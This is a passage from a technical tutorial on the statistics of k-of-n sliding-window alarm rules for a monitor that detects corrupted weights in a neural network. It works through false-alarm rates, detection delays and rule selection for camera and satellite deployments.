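A designer can also choose a tolerable window probability P and solve for p0, which is approximately (P/C(n, k))^(1/k). To design his radio detector, Dillard fixed the false-alarm probability, solved the binomial sum for p0 at each value of k, and derived the receiver's threshold from the result. A four-of-six rule could match TERMon's two-of-three window probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ with a detector that flags about 7% of healthy inferences, nearly seven times as many as the present one. Narrower ranges would produce that higher rate and would also raise p1, but the increase in p1 would have to be measured.

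### Windows that straddle the start of a threat

When a threat begins, the register still holds flags from healthy inferences. With a two-of-three rule, the first window after the start contains one threatened inference and two healthy ones, the second contains two threatened and one healthy, and the third contains only threatened inferences. The binomial formula requires the same p for every inference in a window, so it applies only to the third of these windows.

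The *Poisson binomial distribution* covers this case. It describes the number of successes in independent trials that each have their own probability. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, give the probability of exactly j successes as a sum over every set A of j positions:

P(exactly j) = Σ [product of p_i for i in A] × [product of (1 − p_i) for i not in A].

The window probability is the sum of these values from j = k to n. If every p_i is the same, all sets of a given size contribute equally and the formula becomes the binomial one.

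Take the second window after the weakest harmful fault begins. Its oldest inference is healthy, with a flag probability of 0.0103, and the other two have a probability of 0.665. The same four strings raise an alarm, but their probabilities now differ:

| Flags (oldest to newest) | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 | 0.9897 × 0.665 × 0.665 | 0.4377 |
| 1 0 1 | 0.0103 × 0.335 × 0.665 | 0.0023 |
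| 1 1 0 | 0.0103 × 0.665 × 0.335 | 0.0023 |
| 1 1 1 | 0.0103 × 0.665 × 0.665 | 0.0046 |

The total probability of an alarm in this window is 0.447. The healthy inference contributes almost nothing to it, so an alarm at this point nearly always requires flags on both threatened inferences. Repeating the calculation for the other windows shows how the probability rises after the threat starts.

| Threatened inferences in the window | p1 = 66.5% | p1 = 13.6% |
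|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.29% |
| 2 | 44.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 5.0% |

The order of the inferences does not affect the total, so the same figures apply in reverse as a threat leaves the window. Dillard points out that a signal lasting L observations appears in L + n − 1 windows. Up to 2(n − 1) of these are mixed. Under a two-of-three rule, a disturbance lasting three inferences affects five windows, only one of which is fully threatened. Under the same rule, a corrupted weight that nobody repairs produces two mixed windows, and every later window is fully threatened.

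Using the average rate in the binomial formula gives a poor estimate for a mixed window. With one threatened inference at 66.5%, the average rate over the window is 22.9%, and the formula gives an alarm probability of 13.3%, while the correct figure is 1.4%. Tang and Tang present a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding that explains the direction of this error. Among all sets of independent trials with the same expected number of successes, equal probabilities spread the count most widely. Therefore, if k exceeds the expected number of flags by at least one, unequal rates within the window cannot make an alarm more likely than the formula predicts. The theorem applies here because the expected number is 0.69 and k is 2. In the second window the expected number is 1.34, which is too close to k for the theorem to determine the direction of the error. The formula gives 42.0% for that window, slightly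 below the correct 44.7%.

The healthy flag rate can also vary within one window. If the two kinds of scene from the earlier example alternate frame by frame instead of lasting for long stretches, the average window probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a constant rate and 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ for long stretches. The average flag rate is the same in all three cases. *Optimized Bernoulli Trial Technique for M Out of N Binary Integration* (Golestani and Mallean, 2008) describes a similar problem in a radar that deliberately switches its pulse-repetition frequency between events. Different unwanted echoes interfere each time, so the count no longer follows a binomial distribution.

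For long windows, adding up every set of positions is slow, but a program can build the distribution one inference at a time. It starts with a count of 0, which has probability 1. For each new inference with flag probability p, it updates every count j:

new P(j) = old P(j) × (1 − p) + old P(j − 1) × p.

After n updates, the program adds the probabilities for counts of k or more. The same calculation works for a register that starts empty, because each unused place is equivalent to an inference with p = 0. After two inferences, a healthy two-of-three monitor has an alarm probability of p0², or about 0.01%, which is a third of its value once the register is full.

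### Neither an hourly rate nor a delay

The window probability describes a single window. *Cumulative Track-Initiation Probability as a Basis for Assessing Sonar-System Performance* (Fewell and Thredgold, 2009) analyses a sonar that starts a track after three detections in five pings. Fewell and Thredgold call the probability for one group of five pings "local", and also calculate the cumulative probability that a track has started on the current ping or any earlier one. The local probability cannot be used to compare sonars that ping at different rates. Similarly, two AI monitors can have the same window probability even if one processes 30 times as many inferences an hour.

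At 30 frames a second, a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ means that an average of 34 healthy windows an hour satisfy TERMon's two-of-three rule. Dillard notes that this average holds even though successive windows overlap. The operator will usually see fewer than 34 separate alarms, however, because one alarm can span several overlapping windows. Under the four-of-six rule, one healthy window in 6.0 million satisfies the rule on average, whereas Sateesan and Dushku's mean time to false alarm is 9.2 million inferences.

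The figure of 0.739 for the weakest harmful fault is the probability that a full window raises an alarm, whether or not an earlier window has already done so. It is not a detection delay. Each window shares two of its three flags with the next, so a designer cannot calculate the chance of an alarm within ten windows by treating them as ten independent attempts.

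## From one window to false alarms per day and detection delay

Twelve inferences contain ten overlapping windows of three. With the weakest harmful fault in TERMon's experiments (p1 = 0.665), a full window fails to raise an alarm with probability 0.261. The chance that all ten windows fail is 1.7 in a thousand. Treating the windows as independent would give 0.261¹⁰, or about 1.5 in a million, which is more than a thousand times too low. Neighbouring windows share two of their three inferences, so when one has too few flags, the next usually does too.

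The same mistake also overstates the number of false alarms. The mean time to false alarm is 4,834 inferences, but the mistake gives 3,164, the reciprocal of the 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ probability that a healthy window satisfies the two-of-three rule. The true time is longer because windows that satisfy the rule tend to come in groups. Calculating either figure correctly requires following the register from one inference to the next.

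### The two-of-three rule as a chain of three states

Until the first alarm, the only history that matters is whether each of the last two windows was flagged. If both had been flagged, the alarm would already have been raised, which leaves the three states in the table.

| State | Last two flags | If the next inference is clear | If the next inference has a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 0 | Quiet | Fresh |
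| Fresh | 0 1 | Fading | alarm |
| Fading | 1 0 | Quiet | alarm |

This is a Markov chain because the next state depends only on the present state and the next flag. The number of flags in the register is not a Markov process by itself, as Dillard points out for his radio detector. A count of 1 could mean Fresh or Fading, and a Fresh flag stays in the register one inference longer than a Fading one.

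Let p be the flag rate, q = 1 − p, and E the expected number of further inferences before the alarm. Each state costs one inference and then leads to another state or to the alarm:

E(Quiet) = 1 + q E(Quiet) + p E(Fresh)

E(Fresh) = 1 + q E(Fading)

E(Fading) = 1 + q E(Quiet)

Putting the third equation into the second gives E(Fresh) = 1 + q + q² E(Quiet). Putting that into the first and collecting terms gives

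p(1 − q²) E(Quiet) = 1 + p(1 + q).

Since 1 − q² = p(2 − p), the expected wait from an empty register is

E(Quiet) = 1/(p²(2 − p)) + 1/p.

In *On a Waiting Time Distribution in a Sequence of Bernoulli Trials*, Koutras (1996) used a different method to derive the mean wait for two flags in a window of any length n as (2 − qⁿ⁻¹)/(p(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)). For n = 3, this reduces to the formula above.

The healthy case can be checked by reasoning about single flags. At p0 = 0.0103, a flag arrives after an average of 97.1 inferences. It leads to an alarm if either of the next two inferences is also flagged, which happens 2.05% of the time, so an alarm takes an average of 48.8 attempts. Each attempt takes an average of 97.1 inferences to produce the first flag and another 2.0 to see what follows it, so the average wait for an alarm is 4,834 inferences.

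| Stream | Flag rate | 1 ÷ window probability | Mean wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.03% | 3,164 | 4,834 |
| House numbers | 13.6% | 19.8 | 36.4 |
| Weakest harmful fault | 66.5% | 1.35 | 3.20 |

For the weakest harmful fault, inverting the window probability gives a delay of less than two inferences, which is impossible because a two-of-three rule with an empty register needs at least two. The mean delay of 3.20 inferences counts both the first threatened inference and the one that raises the alarm. Koutras shows that the distribution of waiting times has a single peak. Here the peak is at two inferences, when 44% of alarms occur, and occasional slow detections raise the mean above two.

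A device that has been running for a while may have a false positive in its register when the fault begins. Averaging over the three possible starting states reduces the mean delay from 3.20 to 3.17 inferences. Assuming an empty register therefore slightly overstates the delay, but the difference is too small to matter.

### Why healthy alarm windows come in groups

Nearly every false alarm from a two-of-three rule involves exactly two flags, which are equally likely to be adjacent or to have one clear inference between them. An adjacent pair satisfies the rule in two consecutive windows, while a separated pair does so in only one. Each group of alarm windows therefore contains 1.5 windows on average, so the average time between groups is about 1.5 times what it would be if every window were counted as a separate alarm.

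For a general k-of-n rule with a small p, this ratio is n/k. Almost every healthy window that satisfies the rule contains exactly k flags, and all arrangements of those flags are equally likely. The window is the first of its group only if its newest inference has a flag, since otherwise the previous window would already have contained all k. The newest place is one of n places, of which k hold flags, so a fraction k/n of these windows start a new alarm. With P for the window probability,

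mean time to false alarm ≈ (n/k) × 1/P.

For two-of-three, this gives 4,746 inferences, 1.8% below the exact 4,834. For four-of-six, 1/P is 6.02 million and n/k is again 1.5, so the estimate is 9.03 million.

Counting the starts directly is more accurate. An alarm starts when the new inference has a flag, the inference that drops out of the register is clear, and the n − 1 inferences between them contain exactly k − 1 flags. The probability of this at any given inference is

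C(n − 1, k − 1) pᵏ qⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹.

For four-of-six, this is 10p⁴q³, or one start per 9.17 million healthy inferences. About 0.5% of starts are repeats, where the count briefly falls below four and then one more flag brings it back. Excluding them gives a mean time of 9.2 million inferences, the figure that Sateesan and Dushku report.

The grouping also affects a common shortcut for longer periods, which sets the probability of at least one alarm to 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of windows that satisfy the rule. This treats those windows as if they occurred independently at random. *Poisson approximation for two scan statistics with rates of convergence* (2014) attributes the approximation to Dembo and Karlin and explains that it needs particular conditions on the threshold, the window and the sequence length. "Clumping" makes the approximation fail when the threshold is proportional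 to the window length. For two-of-three over 1,800 healthy inferences, λ is 0.568 and the shortcut gives a 43% chance of a false alarm, while the correct chance is 31%.

At 30 frames a second, the 34 healthy windows an hour that satisfy TERMon's rule amount to about 22 separate alarms.

### Detection within a deadline

For a device that must react within a fixed time, the useful figure is the probability of an alarm by a given inference, because a mean delay of 3.2 inferences does not show how often detection takes ten. One way to find this probability is to add up the probabilities of all flag sequences that raise no alarm by that inference and subtract the total from one.

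Under two-of-three, a sequence raises no alarm if at least two clear inferences separate each flag from the next. To count such sequences of length m with j flags, we reserve two clear inferences after every flag except the last. This leaves m − 2(j − 1) places in which to put the j flags, so there are C(m − 2(j − 1), j) sequences, each with probability pʲqᵐ⁻ʲ. For nine inferences of the weakest harmful fault, the sum over j is as follows.

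| Flags in nine inferences | Silent sequences | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.00095 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.00440 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.00416 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.0096, so the rule raises an alarm by the ninth inference with probability 99.0%. For twelve inferences, 129 of the 4,096 possible sequences trigger no alarm. Their total probability is 0.0017, so the chance of detection is 99.8%. Sateesan and Dushku give at least 99% within twelve inferences for this fault, which is correct but conservative, since the rule already reaches 99% by the ninth.

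A recursion gives the same numbers with less work. Let S(m) be the probability that m inferences pass without an alarm. A silent sequence starts either with a clear inference or with a flag and two clear ones, and whatever follows must also be silent. Hence

S(m) = q S(m − 1) + pq² S(m − 3), for m of 3 or more,

with S(0) = S(1) = 1 and S(2) = 1 − p². Koutras gives the recursion for any window with k = 2 and credits the three-inference case to S. W. Roberts, who published it in 1958 in a study of control charts. Three cells of a spreadsheet are enough to start it.

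A simpler calculation gives a lower limit on the detection probability. Twelve inferences divide into four separate windows of three, which share no flags and are therefore independent. All four miss the fault with probability 0.2615⁴, or 0.0047. The sliding rule checks these four windows and six others, so it detects the fault at least 99.5% of the time. This calculation needs only the window probability, but its miss probability is nearly three times the exact value.

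Weaker threats take longer to detect. At 30 frames a second, the two-of-three rule raises an alarm on the stream of house-number photographs within one second (30 inferences) 56% of the time, within three seconds (90 inferences) 92% of the time, and within five seconds (150 inferences) 98.6% of the time. A change of scene that lasts for hours leaves ample time to detect it.

### Naus's formula for four-of-six

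For four-of-six, the silent sequences no longer follow a simple spacing rule. Three flags can lie side by side without an alarm, and whether a fourth raises one depends on the positions of all three. Statisticians had already solved the same problem for the *scan statistic*, which is the largest number of events in any window of fixed length as the window moves across the data. Epidemiologists use it to judge whether a cluster of cases is larger than chance would produce. A k-of-n rule raises no alarm over a stretch exactly when the scan statistic for that stretch is below k.

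Joseph Naus published an exact formula for a stretch of two window lengths in 1982. Amarioarei (2014), in *Approximations for Multidimensional Discrete Scan Statistics*, reproduces it. Let b(j; n) be the binomial probability of exactly j flags in n inferences, and F(j; n) the probability of at most j. The probability of no alarm in 2n inferences is then

F(k − 1; n)² − (k − 1) b(k; n) F(k − 2; n) + np b(k; n) F(k − 3; n − 1).

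The first term is the chance that two separate windows both fail. The other two terms correct it for the windows that lie partly in each half. For four-of-six and p1 = 0.665, the ingredients are:

- F(3; 6) = 0.3229
- b(4; 6) = 0.3292
- F(2; 6) = 0.1018
- F(1; 5) = 0.0461

The three terms are then 0.1043, −0.1005 and +0.0605, which sum to 0.0643. The rule therefore detects the fault within twelve inferences 93.6% of the time, as Sateesan and Dushku report. Two separate windows of six would give only 89.6%. For two-of-three over six inferences, the formula gives 0.0684 − 0.0167 = 0.0517, which matches S(6) from the recursion.

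| Alarm by inference | Two-of-three | Four-of-six |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 0% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 19.6% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 67.7% |
| 9 | 99.0% | 84.7% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 93.6% |
| 18 | over 99.9% | 98.8% |

Four-of-six takes a mean of about 6.7 inferences to detect a fault, roughly twice as long as two-of-three. After 18 inferences, it has not yet detected about one fault in 85. Detection is slow when a run of clear inferences pushes earlier flags out of the register and the count has to build up again.

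### The general chain and its size

Naus's formula applies to one length of time and a constant flag rate. He also found a longer formula for periods three windows long and a general method for any whole number of windows. The general method sums determinants (calculated from matrices) over every way of dividing the flags among the windows. Amarioarei calls it complex and slow, and notes that Naus considered it workable only for small windows and moderately long sequences.

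A Markov chain has no such restriction on the length of the sequence. Dillard treated the contents of an n-place register as a binary number, which gives 2ⁿ states. Each new flag doubles the number, discards the oldest digit and adds 0 or 1. To find the probability of detection, his method goes through these steps:

1. Give every possible register its probability under healthy operation.
2. Set the probability of every register with k or more flags to zero, because those cases have already raised an alarm.
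3. Move the remaining probability forward by one inference, using the flag rate that applies at that moment.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the period.

The probability that remains after the alarm cases are removed a final time is the probability that no alarm occurred. Step 3 can use a different rate each time, so the mixed windows at the start and end of a threat need no special treatment. In Dillard's version, step 2 also removes cases where a false alarm was already present when the signal arrived, and counts them as detections.

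The only difficulty is the number of states. The chain only needs to track the last n − 1 flags, because the oldest flag drops out before the next decision. It can also leave out combinations that have already raised an alarm. For four-of-six, these two changes reduce Dillard's 64 states to 26. J. B. Nelson addressed this problem for radar in a 1978 paper on minimal-order models for false-alarm calculations.

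Amarioarei describes a later reduction that the statistician James Fu published in 2001. Fu lists the shortest patterns that can raise an alarm. Each starts and ends with a flag, contains exactly k flags and is at most n inferences long. For two-of-three, these are 11 and 101. The chain then only has to record how much of a pattern the latest flags have completed. An old flag no longer counts once it is certain to leave the register before enough new flags could join it. For example, if the last five inferences of a four-of-six monitor are 10000, the lone flag will leave the register after one more inference, so the state is equivalent to 00000.

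For two-of-three, Fu's method produces the same three states as the table above. For four-of-six it produces 20, and for k-of-n it produces C(n, k − 1). A five-of-twenty rule therefore needs 4,845 states, compared with more than a million for the full register. Each state leads to only two others, so an ordinary computer can follow the chain through thousands of inferences in seconds. In 2008, G. Nuel published a way to build the smallest chain automatically, and biologists have used it to search for patterns in sequence data.

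If the chain is still too large, you can bound or approximate the probability of silence. *Tight Bounds and Approximations for Scan Statistic Probabilities for Discrete Data* (Glaz and Naus, 1991) derives upper and lower limits for the probability that a window of given length never reaches k. A cruder approach assumes that each further n inferences multiply the probability of silence by a constant factor. For two-of-three and the weakest harmful fault, S(6) is 0.0517 and S(9) is 0.0096, so this approach gives 0.00177 for S(12), compared with an exact value of 0.00174.

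In *Performance Evaluation of K out of N Detector*, Norouzi, Greco and Nayebi (2006) give an exact recursion for rules that require n flags in a row and an approximate one for k-of-n rules. They tested the approximation for a nine-of-ten rule on a million simulated sequences of 2,000 bits and found almost complete agreement, but they warn that it can be far off when k is not close to n. TERMon doesn't need the approximation, because its windows are short and the exact chain has at most a few dozen states.

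### Converting inferences to clock time

None of these results depends on how fast the device runs. Dividing a mean time to false alarm by the number of inferences per second gives the time in seconds.

| Inference rate | Two-of-three | Four-of-six |
|---|---|---|
| 30 a second | 2.7 minutes | 3.55 days |
| 1 a second | 81 minutes | 106 days |
| 1 a minute | 3.4 days | 17.5 years |

At 30 inferences a second, a device completes 2,592,000 inferences a day. If it clears its register after each alarm, the mean number of inferences until the next false alarm stays the same, so the expected number of false alarms a day is 2,592,000 divided by that mean. Two-of-three would produce 536 false alarms a day and four-of-six 0.28. The rule in TERMon's prototype is therefore far too sensitive to be used to trigger a restart or a reload of the weights on a continuous camera feed, though it might be acceptable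 on a sensor that takes one reading a minute.

Detection times shrink in the same proportion. At 30 a second, the mean delay in detecting the weakest harmful fault is 0.11 seconds with two-of-three and 0.22 seconds with four-of-six. The stricter four-of-six rule adds about a tenth of a second of delay and makes false alarms about 1,900 times rarer.

Sampling error in p0 makes these times uncertain. Across the Wilson limits for p0, the mean time to false alarm ranges from 1.7 to 4.1 minutes for two-of-three and from 1.5 to 8.3 days for four-of-six. These ranges still assume independent flags.

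### A mean time or a probability over a stated period

The wait for a rare false alarm varies widely. When the mean time to false alarm is 3.55 days, half of all waits end within two and a half days. Some statisticians therefore object to specifying the mean at all.

Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, propose to limit the probability of a false alarm within the next m observations, given that none has occurred so far. The limit has to hold wherever the stretch of m observations begins. They show that this requirement is stricter than one on the mean. If the probability never exceeds α, the mean time to false alarm must be at least

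1 + m(1/α − 1).

The reverse does not hold. Suppose that half the time a monitor raises a false alarm within a minute of being switched on, and otherwise it runs for 7.1 days before raising one. Its mean time to a false alarm is also about 3.55 days, but no operator would consider it equivalent to the four-of-six rule. Both would meet a requirement on the mean, but this monitor would fail a 30% limit on the chance of a false alarm in any single day.

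Norouzi and colleagues also define a false alarm as at least one detection anywhere in M samples of noise. In their example, the radar collects 200 samples per run and may raise a false alarm in at most one run in 10,000. For a rule that needs two flags in a row, the healthy flag rate must be no more than 0.07%. Applying the same limit to a single window of two samples would allow a rate of 1%, about fourteen times as high.

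According to Sokolov and colleagues, the mean is an adequate measure only if the time to false alarm is close to geometric, which means that the chance of an alarm at the next inference stays the same however long the monitor has been running. With independent flags and a constant p0, a k-of-n rule comes very close to this. The standard deviation of a geometric waiting time is almost equal to its mean when alarms are rare. For two-of-three, Koutras's variance formula gives a standard deviation of 4,832 inferences, compared with the mean of 4,834. The two measures are then interchangeable. If μ is the mean time to false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm in m inferences is approximately

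α ≈ 1 − e^(−m/μ),

and when m is much smaller than μ, this is simply m/μ.

| Period at 30 inferences a second | Two-of-three | Four-of-six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 31% | 0.02% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | practically certain | 1.2% |
| 1 day | practically certain | 25% |
| 1 week | practically certain | 86% |

The objection is stronger when p0 changes with the scene. The camera in the earlier example alternates between long periods of easy scenes (p0 = 0.2%) and difficult ones (p0 = 1.86%). Under the two-of-three rule, the chance of a false alarm in ten minutes is 13% on the easy scenes and almost 100% on the difficult ones. A mean for the whole day hides this difference. The measure that Sokolov and colleagues propose would reveal the problem because it has to hold for the worst ten minutes.

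They argue similarly that if a threat does its damage within a known time, the designer should maximise the probability of detection within that time, because a later alarm is as bad as none. They accept the mean delay as a measure where late detection is still useful, as with air pollution or contaminated water. A corrupted weight can be either kind of threat. If the model sorts archived images, someone can run them again after the repair, so the mean delay is a reasonable measure. If the model steers a vehicle, the table showing the probability of an alarm by each successive inference is more relevant.

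Sateesan and Dushku say that choosing a rule for a particular deployment requires an explicit time horizon, but they do not set one for TERMon. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm in a day needs a mean time to a false alarm of about 99.5 days, or 258 million inferences at 30 a second. The bound from Sokolov and colleagues gives almost the same figure, 99 days. The mean time is 28 times too short with four-of-six and about 53,000 times too short with two-of-three.

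## Choosing k, n and the flag threshold for a deployment

A designer whose rule gives too many false alarms can raise k, narrow the window or make the flags themselves rarer. Each change also affects the detection delay, so it helps to fix the requirements before comparing rules. The work then goes in this order:

1. Count the inferences the device completes in a day.
2. Decide how many false alarms are tolerable over a stated period. If the period contains N inferences and the operator accepts an average of a false alarms in it, the mean time to false alarm must be at least N/a. If the operator instead accepts a small probability α of any false alarm, it must be about N/α.
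3. Work out the deadline for detection and express it in inferences.
4. Choose the weakest threat that the alarm has to catch, and take p1 from it.
5. List the candidate rules. For each k, start with n = k and widen the window as far as the false-alarm limit allows, but no further than the deadline.
6. Compare the candidates by their probability of an alarm before the deadline, or by their mean delay if late detection is still useful.
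7. Choose a reset policy and recalculate the number of alarms.

Step 5 leaves only one candidate for each k. Any k flags that fit in a window of n inferences also fit in a window of n + 1, so widening the window never delays an alarm, and its only drawback is more false alarms. Widening it past the deadline adds false alarms without making detection by the deadline any more likely.

The false-alarm limit comes before the delay because a threshold set to meet a target delay can be looser than necessary. A stricter one may catch the attack at the same moment with fewer false positives. For this reason, Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2025), in *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors*, fix an acceptable false-positive rate and then measure the delay. They found no industry standard for that rate and used 1%, as earlier studies of the same data had done. An operator has to derive the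 limit from what a false alarm costs.

### Five rules compared

The table gives the mean number of inferences until an alarm, starting from an empty register, with p0 = 1.03%. The last three columns give detection delays for the weakest harmful fault in TERMon's experiments, a fault that causes a flag on every inference, and a steady stream of house-number photographs.

| Rule | Mean time to false alarm | Delay, p1 = 66.5% | Delay, p1 = 100% | Delay, p1 = 13.6% |
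|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-of-one | 97 | 1.5 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Two-of-two | 9,523 | 3.8 | 2 | 61 |
| Two-of-three | 4,834 | 3.2 | 2 | 36 |
| Three-of-three | 925,000 | 7.2 | 3 | 459 |
| Four-of-six | 9.2 million | 6.7 | 4 | 488 |

For the weakest harmful fault, four-of-six is better than three-of-three on both counts, although it needs one more flag. About a third of the inferences are clear despite the fault. A single clear inference restarts the three-of-three count, while four-of-six tolerates two in its window. A full window raises an alarm 67.7% of the time with four-of-six and 29.4% of the time with three-of-three.

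On healthy inferences, the probability that an alarm starts is about p0³ under a three-of-three rule and about 10p0⁴ under a four-of-six rule. The four-of-six probability is therefore 10p0 times the three-of-three probability, or about a tenth of it here. Requiring a fourth flag makes a false alarm 97 times less likely, while the extra ways of arranging the flags make it only ten times more likely. This advantage disappears if p0 approaches 10%.

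Three-of-three is the faster rule when p1 exceeds about 73%, because clear inferences are then too rare to interrupt a run of flags often. Seven of the ten harmful FP32 models had flag rates above that level. However, three-of-three never saves more than one inference and raises ten times as many false alarms, so it is hard to justify for this detector.

### From harm to a deadline

A designer finds the deadline by working backwards from the harm. Suppose a machine could hit something 1.2 seconds after its camera begins to misguide it, and the brake takes 0.4 seconds to stop the machine. The monitor then has 0.8 seconds to raise the alarm, or 24 inferences at 30 a second. Any time the device spends computing features or passing on the signal reduces this further.

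If the machine's speed or position changes, so does the deadline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate it while the system runs:

1. They take the most recent estimate of the system's state that has already left the detection window without an alarm. Newer estimates might come from sensors under attack.
2. They work out a region containing every state the system could reach after one step, two steps and so on, given the limits of its actuators and a bounded disturbance.
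3. The deadline is the last step before this region touches the unsafe states. The region is larger than the true set of reachable states, so the deadline errs on the early side.

The detector averages the gap between predicted and measured states over a window as long as the deadline, up to a fixed maximum. Near danger, it reacts sooner but raises more false alarms.

The tests covered five simulated systems, including an aircraft's pitch control and a quadrotor, under three kinds of sensor attack, with 100 runs for each combination. The detector missed the deadline in 1,132 of the 1,500 runs with a fixed window and in 96 with an adaptive window. However, the number of runs with too many false alarms rose from 224 with the fixed window to 478 with the adaptive one. Of the adaptive window's 96 missed deadlines, 76 came from the 100 runs of a turning vehicle with delayed sensor readings.

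A k-of-n rule can take longer than one window to raise an alarm, because flags can be too sparse to reach k within n inferences. Four-of-six fails to detect the weakest harmful fault within six inferences 32% of the time. Zhang and colleagues treat the window length as the maximum delay, but a designer using a k-of-n rule has to calculate the probability of an alarm by the deadline, even if n equals the deadline.

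A k-of-n monitor could also change rules as the deadline moves, for instance from four-of-six to two-of-three as a vehicle nears an obstacle. When it shortens the window, it should first run the new rule over its stored flags. Zhang and colleagues' detector makes the same check because data from the older part of the long window would otherwise not undergo the stricter test.

Some harm accumulates gradually. Puccetti and Ceccarelli convert detection delays into the damage done before detection. In one of their cases, an attacker scans a transport control system for open network ports at 30 ports a second. One detector takes 10 seconds to detect the scan, by which time the attacker has scanned 300 ports. Another takes 1.24 seconds, which limits the scan to 37. An operator who can tolerate 100 scanned ports needs detection within 3.3 seconds.

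The same conversion works for a corrupted model. The weakest harmful fault lowers the accuracy of TERMon's network by 49.6 percentage points, so it adds an error in about half of all inferences. A mean delay of 3.2 inferences therefore allows about 1.6 extra errors, and a mean delay of 6.7 allows about 3.3. Either number is negligible if each error is a misfiled photograph.

A mean delay can leave out the worst cases, because an attack that is never detected has no delay to average. Puccetti and Ceccarelli therefore also report the share of attacks detected. On the transport system, their detector with the shortest mean delay, 6.8 seconds, detected only half of the attacks. The probability of an alarm by the deadline avoids this problem because a missed threat counts as a failure.

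### A fast camera whose alarm stops a machine

Suppose the camera in the braking example runs at 30 inferences a second, and its owner accepts an average of one false stop every 30 days. The mean time to false alarm must be at least 77.8 million inferences. The deadline is 24 inferences, and the weakest threat has p1 = 66.5%. To allow for sampling error, the designer uses the upper Wilson limit for p0, which is 1.28%.

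At that rate, no rule with k of 4 or less is strict enough. Even four-of-four, which has the fewest false alarms of any rule with k = 4, has a mean time to false alarm of only 38 million inferences. The window can be up to 8 inferences wide with k = 5, 16 with k = 6, and the full 24 inferences of the deadline with k = 7.

| Rule | Mean time to false alarm | Mean delay (inferences) | Alarm within 24 inferences |
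|---|---|---|---|
| Two-of-three | 1.7 minutes | 3.2 | over 99.99% |
| Four-of-six | 1.5 days | 6.7 | 99.8% |
| Four-of-four | 15 days | 12.3 | 90% |
| Five-of-eight | 34 days | 8.2 | 99.5% |
| Six-of-sixteen | 34 days | 9.0 | at least 99.96% |
| Seven-of-24 | 86 days | 10.5 | 99.996% |

Of the rules that meet the false-alarm limit, five-of-eight has the shortest mean delay, but it misses the deadline for roughly one fault in 200. Seven-of-24 takes two inferences longer on average but misses the deadline for only one fault in about 26,000. Its window covers the whole period up to the deadline, so early flags still count. If a late alarm is as bad as none, seven-of-24 is the best of these choices. Raising k to eight with the same window makes missed deadlines about five times as frequent.

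The longer window needs only 24 bits of storage, which is little compared with the 6,121 single-bit registers that Sateesan and Dushku report their prototype already uses. The greater risk is assuming that flags are independent, because 24 successive frames show 0.8 seconds of nearly the same scene. If something ordinary in that scene raises the flag rate, several false positives can occur together.

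### A remote sensor that is costly to restore

Now suppose a satellite instrument runs the same model once a minute. Restoring its weights uses scarce radio time and interrupts observation, so the operator accepts an average of one unnecessary restoration every five years. The instrument runs only 2.63 million inferences in that time, about as many as the camera completes in a day.

When p0 is 1.28%, a three-of-three rule is still too sensitive, with a false alarm about every 11 months. Four-of-seven averages one every 3.7 years, which is still too often. Four-of-six averages one every 7.4 years, which is acceptable for the satellite, although the same rule would stop the camera's machine every day and a half.

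Staff on the ground can rerun the affected images, so the mean delay matters more than a deadline. Four-of-six detects the weakest harmful fault in 6.7 minutes on average and within 18 minutes 98.8% of the time. Two-of-three would detect it about three and a half minutes sooner but cause more than 500 unnecessary restorations in five years.

An average of one false alarm every 7.4 years means a 49% chance of at least one during a five-year mission. With the measured p0 of 1.03%, the chance is 25%. If one unnecessary restoration would be a serious loss, the operator should directly limit the probability of any false alarm during the mission. A 5% limit requires a mean of about 51 million inferences between false alarms, and no rule with k = 4 can achieve that at the upper limit for p0. A five-of-eight rule lowers the chance to 3% and adds only a minute and a half to the mean detection delay.

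### Weak drift

These rules are much slower if the threat only slightly raises the flag rate. At p1 = 13.6%, the mean delay is 36 inferences for two-of-three and 488 for four-of-six. Those delays are 1.2 and 16 seconds on the camera, and 36 minutes and about eight hours on the satellite.

Whether eight hours is too long depends on the cause. A lens that degrades over months leaves plenty of time, and four-of-six would raise an alarm within a day about 95% of the time. If the operator needs a faster response, raising k and n together helps. With five-of-fifteen, false alarms on the satellite occur about once in 6.4 years, which still meets the original limit, and the mean delay for the weakest harmful fault rises from 6.7 to 7.5 minutes. For the drift, a full window of fifteen raises an alarm with probability 4.3%, so an alarm would take about 23 separate windows on average, or less than six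 hours, and sliding the window makes the true mean shorter.

A device can also run two rules on the same flags. A short window could trigger a restart for severe faults, while a longer one could trigger a request for somebody to inspect the camera. The designer should then divide the tolerable number of false alarms between the two rules, since the total can be as high as the sum of their separate counts.

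### The flag threshold as a second control

The designer can change p0 and p1, which have been fixed so far, by moving the threshold that produces each flag. According to Purdue University's lecture notes on radar, several combinations of pulse threshold and required hits often give the same false-alarm probability. The notes recommend the combination with the highest detection probability. For a sliding window, the designer can hold the mean time to false alarm constant and compare the combinations' detection delays.

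A simplified detector that computes one score per inference shows why a lower flag threshold can be better. Its healthy scores follow a normal distribution, and a threat raises the average score without changing the spread. With a strict threshold, p0 is 1.03% and p1 is 13.6%, as for the house-number stream. Lowering the threshold until p0 is 7% raises p1 to about 40%.

| Design | p0 | p1 | Mean time to false alarm | Mean delay |
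|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict flag, two-of-three | 1.03% | 13.6% | 4,834 | 36 |
| Looser flag, four-of-six | 7% | 40% | 5,377 | 19 |

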